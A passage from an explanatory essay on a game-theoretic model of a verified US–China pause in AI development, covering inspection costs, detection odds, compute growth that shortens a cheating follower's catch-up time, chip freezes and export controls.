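| No danger at all | $750 billion | $877 billion | $1,750 billion | 87% |
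| $1,000 billion | $350 billion | $693 billion | $1,150 billion | 57% |
| $5,000 billion | −$450 billion | $324 billion | $350 billion | 3% |

The damage from a catastrophe cancels out of *T* − *R*, as it did in Tan's comparison, because the state faces the same 20% risk whether it cheats or races. It remains in *C* − *R* because waiting together makes the catastrophe less likely, so the more the two states fear a catastrophe, the less inspection they need. Falling prices alone give them a weak reason to keep an agreement.

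The result depends on how much safety research reduces the risk during the 20 months. If it cut the risk by only 5% a year, the middle row would require a 77% chance of detection. The two states must also agree in advance to share the prize equally when they finally build. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, so good inspections make an agreement possible but don't guarantee one.

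### An agreement that weakens with time

Inspectors have to detect a cheating country before it catches up or pulls ahead. In Gan's scenario, one country is six months ahead of the other when both pause. If the follower then cheated, it would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress would come from copying the leader, and there would be less left to copy as the gap closed.

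Chips keep improving during the pause, however, and the scenario assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began to cheat one year into the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. Inspections would have to become more frequent, and more expensive, to detect the cheating in time. With the payoffs and inspection costs Gan assumes, the agreement would no longer be worthwhile for the two countries once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause.

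If both countries verifiably did the same safety research during the pause, the agreement would last about 25 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the original limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would prevent any agreement. The AI Futures Project's own plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop the clock in Gan's model. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could probably check a freeze more easily than what researchers were doing. Training methods could still improve, though, and a country could improve them in secret on a modest number of chips.

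A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement on these terms even on the first day. Export controls that keep a rival short of chips would therefore make an agreement easier to monitor, but they would also make the rival less willing to accept one that froze its disadvantage.

All of this assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The benefit of the pause also depends heavily on when the danger ends. A 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, but 79% if the other country carries on until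 it finishes too.

Gan's inspections also work by making cheating unprofitable, but they don't reliably prevent it. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, so a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. To keep that chance below 10%, a government would need inspections about three and a half times as intense as either country would be willing to pay for.
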